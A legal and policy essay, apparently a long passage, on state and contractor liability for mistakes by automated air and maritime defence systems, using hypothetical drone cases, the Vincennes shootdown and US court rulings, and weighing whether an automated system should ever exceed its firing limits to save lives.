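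Some legal scholars propose an "abundance of caution" standard for machines that can start an exchange of force. Before deploying one, a state would have to require very high confidence in its performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and test it against other automated systems. This is a proposal for what the law should be, though one could argue that a reasonable state would already do these things.

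Extra testing would reduce mistakes but is a weak guarantee against rare ones. Suppose a system mistakes one harmless contact in 20,000 for an attacker, close to Patriot's per-sortie rate of shooting down coalition aircraft in 2003. A trial with 1,000 realistic contacts has about a 95% chance of revealing no error, because (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 is about 0.95. Testers would need about 60,000 contacts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. They can improve the odds by concentrating on situations that confuse the system, if they can predict which ones will.

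### Three hypothetical cases

Three hypothetical cases from the legal literature show where the standards lead to different results. In each, State A has stationed armed underwater drones at sea to defend itself.

#### A flawed system

Two warships from State B pass lawfully through State A's coastal waters. State A's drones have been through the military's standard tests, but they malfunction, classify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, excessive sensitivity or use in unsuitable waters, and the developers may never find it.

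Under strict liability, State A is responsible. Under the reasonable-mistake standard, it may escape responsibility if the drones were designed, tested and deployed carefully enough. State A should have to prove this, since it holds the records. Its conduct afterwards matters too, because a reasonable state would withdraw the drones and retest them. Even a state with a valid excuse might have to pay for the damage, since the Commission's articles leave that question open.

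Humanitarian law adds little here, because warships are military objectives. The force that killed the sailors could therefore be unlawful without being an attack on civilians.

#### A poisoned system

In the second case, State B secretly corrupts the data used to train State A's drones. The drones then mistake a cruise ship from neighbouring State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre in State C.

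The timing of the sabotage matters. If State B corrupted the data before State A's tests, the tests should probably have revealed the problem, and State A is likely responsible. If State B broke into the drones after the tests and State A had reasonable security, State A has a better defence. It might also plead force majeure, though State C could reply that hacking is a well-known risk of such weapons. Coercion fits poorly as a defence because State B hijacked the drones rather than pressuring anyone into a decision.

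State B may be responsible as well. Corrupting the data is probably an unlawful intervention in State A's affairs, but not a use of force in itself. If State B could foresee that the drones would fire missiles at others, there is a stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against State C. It also took no steps to keep the sabotaged weapons from hitting civilians.

State C has to decide quickly whether to fire back. State A would need to contact it at once, and perhaps share technical evidence of the sabotage, to persuade it that no further attack is coming.

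#### Two systems that provoke each other

In the third case, State A's drones meet State B's drones just outside State A's coastal waters, then approach and use sonar to gather information. State B's drones respond to sonar by jamming it. State A's drones treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. State B's drones treat any shot in their direction as an attack and sink State A's drones.

None of the drones malfunctioned or exceeded its settings. Each state approved a response that might look defensible on its own, and neither had tested its drones against another country's. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, but a drone may not classify them as warnings. A decade ago, such an encounter might have been rare enough to count as force majeure. Now that more states use these drones, both should have foreseen it.

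| Case | Strict liability | Honest and reasonable mistake | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | State A is responsible | State A is responsible unless it can show enough care | State A is probably responsible |
| Poisoned system | State A is responsible unless it has a valid excuse | Depends on State A's security and when the sabotage occurred | State A is probably responsible unless its security was very strong and the sabotage unforeseeable |
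| Mutual provocation | Depends on which side first used unlawful force | Probably both are at fault | Both are more clearly at fault |

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

In the best-known real case, a ship's crew, rather than an automatic system, decided to fire. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, in a suit by victims' families, describes the events. The ship sent a helicopter to investigate Iranian gunboats, and the helicopter reportedly came under fire. The Vincennes then entered Iranian waters and fired on the boats. Minutes later, an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian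 F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis system's data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. The captain, who was fighting gunboats at the same time, relied on those reports.

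The case is almost the reverse of the Tornado case, in which the display was wrong and the crew believed it. The system may still be partly at fault, because a system can hold the right data and present it badly. Critics pointed out that operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which is easy to get wrong under fire.

The United States argued that it had acted in self-defence and suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had wrongly believed an attack was under way. Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. Their statements are some of the best evidence that international law tolerates reasonable mistakes, but they concern a single case and several of the governments were American allies.

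Even if the standard is right, it is doubtful that the Vincennes met it. A state's decision is judged on the information available at the time, and the ship's computer had the correct altitude. The mistake looks more reasonable if it is judged only on what the captain heard.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the Court could rule on the shootdown or the standard of care. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

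### Why the families could not sue

The families in *Koohi* sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several companies for design defects in Aegis. The court threw out both claims without deciding whether anyone had been negligent or whether Aegis was defective.

The Ninth Circuit saw no reason why judges could not assess a claim for damages arising from combat, since the US Supreme Court had in 1900 ordered the return of two Spanish fishing boats that the Navy had seized in wartime. The obstacle to the claim was sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence suits, but not to those that arise from the combat activities of the armed forces "during time of war".

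Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that a significant armed conflict was enough for immunity to apply. It gave three reasons why Congress would want to bar negligence suits arising from combat. Fear of liability might make crews too cautious, it would be odd to compensate only a few of a war's many innocent victims, and few Americans would want to punish service members for acts meant to protect their own lives. The same immunity would have applied if the crew had shot at an airliner deliberately, as long as the person who fired or gave the order was pursuing a military objective or defending people or property.

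The companies had no sovereign immunity of their own. But the court held that federal law displaced the claims against them, because neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to the people the forces fired on. In support, it said the Airbus had "failed to communicate its civilian status", which is hard to reconcile with the Navy's finding that the aircraft was sending a civilian code.

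Courts have protected weapon makers from claims by American victims too. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), the US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a suit over US Marines killed in the 1991 Gulf War by a missile from their own side, after the United States had intervened in the case.

### What a 2026 ruling changed for contractors

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection from lawsuits. Fluor served the US base at Bagram in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative who worked for one of its subcontractors blew himself up in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. The bomb severely injured a soldier, Winston Hencely, who sued Fluor. A lower court rejected his claim because it arose from combat activities under military command, but the Supreme Court revived it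 by six votes to three.

The majority held that the combat exception in the statute protects the government but does not itself cover contractors. A contractor may still have a defence if the suit really challenges a decision by the military. The fact that the harm occurred in a war zone is not enough for that defence, and Fluor had allegedly departed from its instructions.

The ruling concerned a service contract, so its effect on weapon makers is less certain. The Court discussed an earlier decision closer to their position, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), about a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. *Boyle* protects a maker from a design claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the maker warned the government of the dangers. The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner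 for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The air conditioner's maker can obey both the contract and a state law requiring a safety feature, so the contract is no defence.

| Protection in US law | Who benefits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign immunity for combat | The government | Congress can waive it |
| *Koohi* | Makers of weapons used in combat | Doubtful after *Hencely* if the maker departed from its instructions |
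| *Boyle* | Makers of equipment built to a government design | Precise approved specifications, conforming equipment and a warning of dangers |

Suppose a ship's display hides whether an aircraft is climbing. If the Navy approved that layout in detail and the maker warned of the danger, *Boyle* should protect the maker. If the Navy asked only for a display that showed altitude and left the layout to the company, the case looks more like the air conditioner example in *Boyle*, where the maker could still be liable. A maker that concealed a known fault would be in a still weaker position.

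Foreign victims would face a further obstacle: the reasoning in *Koohi* that nobody owes reasonable care to the people under fire. Hencely's case did not raise that issue, because he was an American soldier on an American base. A court could therefore let the families of American pilots sue over a defective missile but refuse the families of foreign airline passengers. That distinction would be hard to defend morally, since the passengers took no part in the fighting.

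Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that such suits would still lead courts to judge military decisions, since contractors would try to blame the armed forces. Because the government is immune, a contractor could also have to pay all the compensation for harm that the military partly caused. His concern is realistic for air defence, where the manufacturer would blame the crew, the crew's settings would be secret, and the evidence might never reach a jury.

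Congress could restore broader protection, as it has for contractors in atomic weapons testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). It could also limit protection to companies that were following specific government orders. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their prices, in which case the government would pay for some of the risk.

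### Should states pay without fault?

In 2016, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, even when the states are not at fault. She calls these violations "war torts", after torts, the civil wrongs for which people can claim damages. She is concerned that such a weapon could cause terrible harm even though nobody had the intent needed for a war crime.

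Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside classified software. The state that gains from the weapon would bear the cost of its accidents, so it would have a reason to prevent even those that outsiders could not trace to negligence. The Space Liability Convention already requires a state to pay without proof of fault if its falling satellite hits an airliner, whereas a state whose missile hits the same airliner may argue that it made a reasonable mistake. Boutin mentions similar schemes for hazardous activities and suggests that states should debate one for military AI. States have not yet adopted one.

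The reasons given in *Koohi* are weaker objections to a scheme in which the treasury pays. A sailor has less cause to hesitate if only the government is liable. Commanders might still narrow their weapons' settings to avoid expensive accidents, which would be welcome near an air route but dangerous if it let missiles through. Compensating only some victims is also unfair, though voluntary payments like those for Flight 655 already create that unfairness.

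Deciding what should trigger payment is harder. If an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate humanitarian law, a scheme limited to violations would give nothing to the victims of such mistakes, who need it most. Payment would have to depend on a result, such as the destruction of a civilian aircraft. Allied aircrews on combat missions would need a separate arrangement, because they are not civilians.

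No-fault compensation could also replace investigation. A rich state might pay after each accident without fixing the software. The ordinary law of state responsibility at least requires assurances that a breach will not recur, so a no-fault scheme would need its own duty to investigate and correct the cause.

If the scheme covered only autonomous weapons, the families of those killed on Flight 655 and Flight PS752 would receive nothing under it, because people decided to fire in both cases. A government could also avoid liability for a highly automated system by having an operator press a button to approve every shot, even if the operator had no time to check any of them. Making the state liable for any missile that destroys a civilian aircraft, whatever mode the system was in, would remove the incentive to do so.

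## Which existing rules let a limit be exceeded to save lives?

Suppose a US Patriot battery is helping to defend an overseas base in wartime. It is under weapons hold, so it may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order. It loses all contact with headquarters, and soon after, its radar shows an unidentified object heading for a barracks three kilometres away, where 200 American soldiers are asleep. The object will arrive in 40 seconds and poses no danger to the battery.

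Several existing rules might apply. Some grant authority before the shot, while others only excuse a person or a state after a breach.

| Rule | Who may invoke it | What must be shown | Effect | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit self-defence | The unit's commander | A hostile act or hostile intent | Authority to fire | The chain of command |
| Defences to disobedience | An accused service member | That the order allowed the shot or was unlawful, or that a defence such as duress applies | No conviction | Commanders, then a court-martial |
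| Distress | A state | No other reasonable way to save the lives of its agent or of people in the agent's care | Excuse for a breach of international law | Other states, and a court if it has jurisdiction |
| Necessity | A state | The only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril | Excuse for a breach of international law | Other states, and a court if it has jurisdiction |
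| Self-defence in the Rome Statute | An accused person | A reasonable and proportionate response to imminent, unlawful force | No conviction | The court's judges |
| Duress in the Rome Statute | An accused person | A necessary and reasonable response to a threat of death or serious injury | No conviction | The court's judges |
| Urgent-need waiver | Four senior Pentagon officials may request it | Urgent military need | Authority to skip the senior review of a weapon | The directive names nobody |

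### Unit self-defence under a hold order

The US standing rules of engagement date from June 2005 and were still current when the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) described them. The Department of Defense (2023) has released a redacted version. Under these rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A battery commander who fires within the self-defence exception to weapons hold has therefore not exceeded the limit.

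The right extends to other US forces "in the vicinity". The released text sets no distance, but soldiers three kilometres away on the same base would probably qualify. Some doubt remains because the U.S. Air Force leaves the defence of others to special instructions, which the battery commander would need to have read before the link failed.

If the soldiers in the barracks were allied, the commander would need a separate authority called collective self-defence, which only the president or the defence secretary can grant. Without it, the self-defence exception would not cover the shot, even though just as many people might die. National self-defence covers American civilians, but only "in certain circumstances", and the department has withheld most of the details.

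The standing rules extend unit self-defence to outsiders in some situations. The commander of a US ship or aircraft that is helping people in distress at sea may defend them as well as the crew. Guidance also covers emergencies in which communications are impaired or there is too little time to contact higher authority. That is very close to the battery's problem, but the guidance concerns American nationals and property at sea.

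Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* treats service members' use of force as an exercise of public authority. This helps explain why the rules can distinguish between American and allied soldiers. A government can limit the authority it grants, but a personal right to protect others would be harder to limit by nationality.

#### Is the track hostile?

Under the standing rules, commanders at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, using all the facts they know at the time, so the battery commander does not need headquarters to confirm the threat. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The force used must not exceed what the threat requires, and the crew should give a warning if time permits.

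Deciding whether this track shows hostile intent is harder. Before firing at an airborne object in self-defence, US forces are supposed to consider how difficult it is to identify, whether civilian aircraft are present, whether it has a crew, and whether it might be lost, in distress, hijacked or carrying defectors. A ballistic trajectory ending at the barracks would settle most of these questions, but a slow aircraft on the same course could be a damaged friendly jet making for the runway.

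If the commander fires and is wrong, the chain of command will ask whether the commander's belief was reasonable. US Central Command accepted "perceived self-defense" after the Tornado shootdown in 2003 and did not discipline anyone.

#### Who can limit the right?

The standing rules treat individual self-defence as part of unit self-defence when people act as a unit, and they let the unit's commander restrict it. An operator who disagrees with the battery commander therefore cannot simply claim a personal right to fire.

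Countries differ on whether a superior may restrict the unit commander. In a handbook for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, Cole and other military lawyers write that some countries treat unit self-defence as both a right and a duty, and others only as a right. Some let higher authority limit it. For example, under the strict Iranian rule in force when Flight PS752 was shot down, a crew without contact with its command was not allowed to fire.

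Self-defence matters in this case mainly because of the hold order. The law of armed conflict generally allows forces to attack enemy aircraft and missiles even when these are not attacking. The hold order is stricter, so the battery commander needs the self-defence exception to comply with it when firing. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that imprecise wording in the standing rules has led many people to see self-defence as the legal basis for fighting in an armed conflict.

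### Disobeying the order

If the soldiers were allied and nobody had authorised defending them, firing would breach the hold order. Article 92 of the US military code makes it an offence to fail to obey a lawful order or regulation, as the Department of the Air Force reminds its personnel in Europe and Africa.

The crew could not easily argue that the order was unlawful. Soldiers must refuse an order to commit an obvious crime, but an order not to fire rarely requires one. Such an order usually has a good purpose, such as protecting friendly aircraft, and it does not become unlawful just because obeying it turns out badly on one occasion.

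Duress is a little more promising. US courts-martial accept it as a defence to most offences, but not to killing an innocent person, if the accused reasonably feared that they or another innocent person would otherwise be immediately killed or seriously injured. But the defence was made for people forced by someone else to commit an offence, and whoever launched the missile is not trying to make the crew disobey orders.

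In practice, the crew's best protection may be a superior's decision not to charge them, which is likely to depend on the result. A commander might receive a medal for destroying a missile and saving 200 allied soldiers, but could go to prison for making the same decision on the same evidence and hitting an airliner.

### Distress and necessity

Distress and necessity are pleas for states, which need them only if they have breached an obligation under international law. Disobeying a hold order is not such a breach. A state might need one of these pleas, however, if its interceptor could reach the track only by crossing a neutral country's airspace without permission.

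Article 24 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN General Assembly noted in 2001, excuses a breach if the person acting for the state (the "author") had no other reasonable way to save their own life or "the lives of other persons entrusted to the author's care". The usual example is a pilot who enters foreign airspace without permission because of a storm or a mechanical failure. The pilot is plainly responsible for the passengers. It is less clear that a battery commander is responsible for soldiers asleep in a barracks three kilometres away, although the case would be stronger if headquarters had assigned the battery to protect the barracks.

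The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires this kind of special relationship and leaves more general emergencies to the plea of necessity. A state also cannot plead distress if it helped to cause the situation, or if its act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril. The Commission's example is a military aircraft full of explosives whose emergency landing might cause a disaster. In the battery's case, the state could not rely on distress if the debris was likely to fall on a crowded town across the border.

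A state can invoke necessity under Article 25 regardless of who was responsible for the people in danger. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The Commission discusses the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil after other measures had failed.

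The "only way" test is demanding. The plea would fail if another battery could have made the interception without crossing the border, or if the soldiers had time to reach a shelter. It would also fail if the state had contributed substantially to the emergency. An interceptor's few seconds in neutral airspace would probably not harm an essential interest of the neutral country, but destroying one of its airliners would.

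Neither plea can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression (Article 26). The Commission also explains that a state cannot plead necessity for breaking a rule designed for extreme danger, as many rules of war were. A government therefore could not plead necessity to justify deliberately firing at civilians.

A successful plea of necessity covers the breach only while the danger lasts, so the battery could not keep using the neutral airspace after the attack ended. The neutral country might still claim compensation for damage. It could also dispute the plea, since the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that a state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

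The lost link makes little difference here, because headquarters could not have waived the neutral country's rights. Neither plea protects the crew, who could still face a court-martial for firing without permission.

### Self-defence and duress before the International Criminal Court

A crew that destroys a missile does not commit a war crime, and a crew that makes an honest mistake about the target normally lacks the knowledge the crime requires. The criminal defences matter when the crew knows that civilians will die. They would matter, for example, if the track were an airliner with 150 passengers that hijackers were steering at the barracks, the crew shot it down, and prosecutors later charged the battery commander with a war crime.

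Self-defence under Article 31 of the International Criminal Court's statute covers someone who acts reasonably, and in proportion to the danger, to defend themselves or another person against an imminent and unlawful use of force. The other person's nationality does not matter, so in this respect the defence is wider than the American rules. In war crimes cases, it also covers defending property essential for survival or for a military mission.

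Taking part in a defensive operation is not enough by itself. The battery commander would have to show that this particular shot was reasonable, and the judges would have to decide whether defending against the hijackers could justify killing the passengers.

Self-defence also requires the force being resisted to be "unlawful". Hijacking an airliner is clearly unlawful, but in a war an enemy may generally attack a barracks full of soldiers. If the track were an ordinary enemy bomber and the interceptor was certain to kill civilians below, the commander might be unable to rely on self-defence. A lawyer could reply that the enemy had started the war illegally, but that would mix the rules on starting wars with those on fighting them.

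The International Criminal Court's judges may accept duress as a defence if a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm to anyone caused the conduct, and the accused acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat without intending to cause a greater harm. The threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond the accused's control, and it does not have to be unlawful.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 1997 that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. The statute has no such bar, but it gives no method for comparing harms, and the comparison in the hijacking case is arguable. The shot would kill 150 passengers to save 200 soldiers, though the passengers would probably die in the crash anyway.

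### The waiver for urgent military need

The urgent-need waiver in U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 removes the senior review of an autonomous weapon before development or fielding. It would not permit the battery to fire under weapons hold. Any of three under secretaries (for policy, for acquisition and sustainment, and for research and engineering) or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can request the waiver, and the deputy secretary can grant it. Nobody could obtain one in 40 seconds.

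The waiver could matter months earlier, if planners expected links to fail and wanted to rush out a new weapon that would fire by itself whenever it lost contact. Because that weapon would be intended to work without supervision, it would need senior review, unlike a Patriot defending an occupied base under an operator's supervision, which is exempt. With a waiver, the new weapon could enter service without senior officials first verifying that it would stay within its limits.

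The waiver leaves the directive's other requirements in place, including those on testing, legal review, human judgment and compliance with the rules of engagement. But it removes an important check on whether the armed services have met them. The directive does not define "urgent military need", set an expiry date for a waiver or require anyone to review the decision later. Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers, which should at least make them harder to overlook.

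### Why it matters whether a rule grants authority

Unit self-defence is the only rule here that authorises the crew to fire. A commander can train them to use it, and headquarters can clarify beforehand whether it covers the barracks. The president could extend it to allied soldiers before the battery deploys. None of this is possible with duress or distress, because both depend on a later judgement about a particular emergency.

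An authority can also create a duty. Unit self-defence is an obligation under the standing rules, so a commander who recognised a missile heading for American soldiers and did nothing would have to explain why. An excuse never obliges anyone to act. If the soldiers were allied and no authority covered defending them, a commander who held fire would have followed the rules, even if the soldiers died.

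### Can a machine act in self-defence?

If the battery's crew have taken cover and the system is running alone, none of the rules in the table gives the machine a right of its own. The standing rules refer to commanders and military members, the Rome Statute to persons, and the distress rule to someone acting for the state who is trying to save lives. A computer has no life to defend and cannot stand trial. One view is therefore that self-defence belongs only to people and their units, and that a person has to judge each threat.

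The other view is that people can exercise self-defence through a machine they set up in advance. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, defends a version of this view for states. She argues that an autonomous weapon "detects" targets that match criteria chosen by people and does not really select them. Whether its use is lawful therefore depends mainly on how people programmed it and whether they activated it in suitable circumstances. No international rule excludes such weapons from self-defence in advance.

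Kleczkowska's argument is strongest for missile defence. An armed attack begins when an enemy launches a missile, even before it hits anything, so intercepting it is a response to an attack. But she goes too far in calling the legality of such systems "indisputable", because a system built to intercept missiles can misidentify an aircraft as one, as Patriot did in 2003.

Kleczkowska is much more cautious about other uses. Force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and whether it is depends on conditions at the time of the attack, which designers cannot fully foresee. A machine might, for example, classify a frightened civilian's behaviour as a threat. She concludes that a person should authorise any strike made before an attack has begun.

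She also thinks that people can do little to correct earlier mistakes once a system is activated. A good counterexample is from 2003, when Patriot officers checked the flight data and spared a US Navy jet, though a crew facing a fast missile may not have time to do the same.

Kleczkowska writes about a state's right under the UN Charter, but her reasoning can also apply to a unit. Suppose the battery commander, while still in contact, had received permission to automatically engage ballistic missiles predicted to land inside the base. If the system then destroyed a missile heading for the barracks, the commander would have exercised the authority through the machine. People who believe self-defence belongs only to units could accept this, since the right would still be the commander's.

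The two views conflict over aircraft. The standing rules require a judgement based on all the facts known at the time, but a setting chosen the day before can reflect only facts that someone anticipated. A computer could check speed, course and IFF, but it would struggle to recognise a defector or a pilot in trouble.

Permission also has to be given before the emergency. If the commander had left the system in semi-automatic mode, no current rule would let it switch itself to automatic, even if it calculated that 200 people were about to die. The excuses would not permit the switch either, because they apply to people and states that have broken a rule and cannot serve as instructions to a computer.

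### Does self-defence cover a vehicle with nobody aboard?

Suppose the track is heading for an uncrewed patrol boat at an empty pier instead of the barracks. Directive 3000.09 waives senior review for weapons that defend such vehicles, so the Pentagon evidently expects to use them this way. But the exemption does not authorise any particular shot, and the battery is still under weapons hold.

The standing rules give some support for firing. Their definition of a hostile act includes an attack on US forces or designated property, and force used directly to impede a mission. If the boat is part of a unit, its commander can argue that an attack on the boat is an attack on the unit. Otherwise, an enemy could destroy a fleet of uncrewed boats without giving the fleet's commander a right to respond in self-defence.

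The opposing argument is that unit self-defence exists to protect people, and an uncrewed boat is more like equipment than a ship's crew. The law of the sea gives this some support. *From technology to law* argues that Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea separates warships from weapons systems by requiring warships to have a crew. Schmitt and Goddard, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, find it unclear whether uncrewed vessels count as ships and unlikely that they are warships.

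Neither point determines whether the battery may fire, because an uncrewed boat can be government property worth defending even if it is not a warship. Whether the attacker has a crew matters more, because shooting down a crewed aircraft to save the boat might kill two people, while destroying a drone would kill no one. The standing rules allow only the force that the threat requires, but they give no guidance on weighing a crew's lives against equipment.

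Most of the excuses would not apply. Distress and duress both require a threat to people, and necessity would require the boat to be an essential interest of the state. Self-defence under the Rome Statute might still be a defence to a war crimes charge if the boat was essential to a military mission. A commander who wants the battery to protect the boat when contact is lost would do better to have the boat designated for protection beforehand, with clear instructions on whether the crew may fire at crewed aircraft to save it.

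## Should an automated defence be allowed to exceed its limit to save lives?

Suppose a base's air defences may fire automatically at ballistic missiles but need an officer's approval to fire at anything else. The system detects what it classifies as a cruise missile, heading for a building where 30 people are asleep. It requests approval and nobody answers. With 20 seconds left, its settings still forbid the shot. If the classification is right and the system holds fire, the 30 people will probably die.

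No existing rule lets an automated defence lift its own limit. Whoever writes the limit could let the system exceed it in an emergency, write specific exceptions into it beforehand, or decide that the limit must hold whatever happens.

### The case for letting the limit give way

Commanders require approval for shots at aircraft to protect people, and this does little harm when somebody has time to answer. When nobody has time, the requirement endangers the people on the ground without necessarily protecting anyone in the air. A sentry ordered to wait for permission would probably still shoot an attacker who was about to throw a grenade into a tent full of sleeping soldiers, and few people would want to punish the sentry for it.

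A headquarters that never lets the system exceed its authority is also choosing to accept some deaths. If the communications link fails or an enemy jams it during a real attack, the system cannot get permission to fire, and some people will die as a result.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes two cases in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks automatic fire is plainly right. In the first, the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael argued that a human operator might not be able to identify the threat by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. In the second, a laser shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep, and Michael asked who could oppose that.

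These are good arguments for automatic fire, but neither case requires a system to exceed its limit, because a commander could authorise both defences in advance. Ninety seconds is also fairly long for missile defence, and a trained operator could often use that time to check a track and veto a mistaken shot.

A more serious difficulty is that an air defence system fires only at objects it classifies as threats, and most threats to a defended place put lives at risk. If the system could exceed its limit whenever it assessed that people were about to die, the limit would hardly ever prevent a shot. Supporters of an emergency exception could require high certainty before it applied, but the exception would then be only as reliable as the system's estimate of its own certainty.

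### The case for holding the limit

An estimate that lives are at risk may be wrong for the same reason as the classification of the target. In 2003 Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, so the crew's own lives appeared to be at stake. The Iranian operator who destroyed Flight PS752 also saw an object that seemed to be flying towards him. An exception for emergencies would have covered both shots, because in each case the error that made the target look hostile also created the apparent emergency.

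A requirement for outside approval is useful because it can still work when the system misclassifies a target, but it loses this advantage if the same classification can switch it off. Requiring more lives to be at stake before the system may exceed its limit does not solve the problem, since a faulty system can report a large attack as easily as a small one. When a Patriot display near Karbala showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, the officers distrusted it and held their fire, whereas a system that weighed the lives at risk would have counted all 15 in favour of firing.

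An enemy able to insert false tracks into a radar picture could also fake an emergency and use the exception to make a battery fire at friendly aircraft. This would be harder if the battery needed separate approval.

Other people rely on the limits too. A pilot returning along an agreed corridor trusts that the batteries below are barred from firing into it. If each battery could fire anyway whenever its computer calculated that lives were at risk, the pilot would have to know how every computer might classify the aircraft's next turn.

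A strict limit can also lead to deaths when the alarm is real, and those deaths may attract less scrutiny than a mistaken shot. Investigators ask why a battery destroyed a friendly jet, but if a missile gets through because a battery was waiting for permission, most of the blame goes to the enemy who launched it. The record of known accidents may therefore make restraint look safer than it is. Whether restraint is safer depends on how often alarms are real and how many people each kind of mistake would kill.

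### How likely must an attack be?

Let p be the chance that an attack is real, L the number of lives that a correct shot saves, and F the number of deaths that a wrong shot causes. Firing causes an average of (1 − p) × F deaths, and never firing causes p × L. Firing is therefore better when:

p > F / (F + L)

In the example, L is 30. If the object might be a friendly jet with two people aboard, the threshold is 2/32, or about 6%. If it might be an airliner with 176 aboard, the threshold is 176/206, or about 85%.

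The formula assumes that the interceptor is equally likely to hit either kind of target, but an airliner is easier to hit than a cruise missile. If the interceptor hit every airliner but only half the missiles, a decision to fire would save 15 lives on average instead of 30, and the thresholds would rise to about 12% and 92%.

A reliable alarm does not guarantee that an attack is likely. Suppose the system raises an alarm for 99% of attackers and for 1% of harmless objects:

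| Hostile tracks | Total tracks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 198 | 8 | 96% |

The same alarm can therefore mean very different things on a quiet night and during a heavy attack. The system can measure an object's speed and course, but the expected share of hostile tracks has to be estimated from military intelligence and knowledge of local traffic. That share also varies by location. Iranian forces were expecting an attack when they destroyed Flight PS752, but an object near an international airport was still much more likely to be an airliner than one approaching from an empty desert.

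At 9%, the formula favours firing if the only aircraft that could be hit by mistake is a two-person jet, even though about ten in eleven such shots would hit a friendly aircraft. Few air forces would accept that. The formula counts only the deaths in one engagement and leaves out the consequences when pilots start avoiding the area or firing at the battery first. It also treats killing one's own airmen as no worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing the same number of people, which many people would dispute.

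A more realistic figure is 82%, the share of Patriot's American engagements in 2003 that were against real missiles. When 30 lives are at stake, 82% is far above the threshold for a two-person jet but slightly below the threshold for a full airliner. A system with that record could reasonably fire where only military aircraft were flying, but not where every mistake would destroy an airliner.

#### Asking first

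Besides firing at once or never firing, the system or its crew can often check with somebody who has better information. Suppose, for illustration, that checking prevents 90% of wrong shots but the delay lets 20% of real attacks through. The average number of deaths is then p × 0.2 × L + (1 − p) × 0.1 × F. The table shows the average deaths per alarm, with L still at 30 and the best choice in bold.

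| Chance that the attack is real | Possible mistaken target | Fire at once | Ask first | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Jet with 2 aboard | 1.8 | **0.7** | 2.7 |
| 9% | Airliner with 176 aboard | 160 | 16.6 | **2.7** |
| 96% | Jet with 2 aboard | **0.1** | 5.8 | 28.8 |
| 96% | Airliner with 176 aboard | 6.8 | **6.5** | 28.8 |

Asking is clearly best for the jet on the quiet night. During the heavy attack, asking is slightly better than firing if the target might be an airliner. On the quiet night, not firing at all is safest for the airliner, because even a 10% chance of repeating the mistake after asking is too high.

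The advantage of asking disappears when time is very short. If a fast missile leaves six seconds for a decision and headquarters needs 20 to reply, a system that waits for the reply will let nearly every real attack through. Improving communications could therefore save more lives than refining the rule on when to exceed the limit. It would also help when holding fire is right, because headquarters could explain what the object is.

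### Writing the exceptions beforehand

Since the right choice depends on the airspace, the threat and the time available, commanders could decide in advance which combinations justify a shot. For the base in the example, they might let the system fire at a suspected cruise missile without approval only if:

- the operator and headquarters have both failed to answer;
- the nearby airport is closed, and no civilian or friendly flight is due within 50 kilometres;
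- two different kinds of sensor agree on the object's speed, height and course;
- the object will hit an occupied building before anyone could reply.

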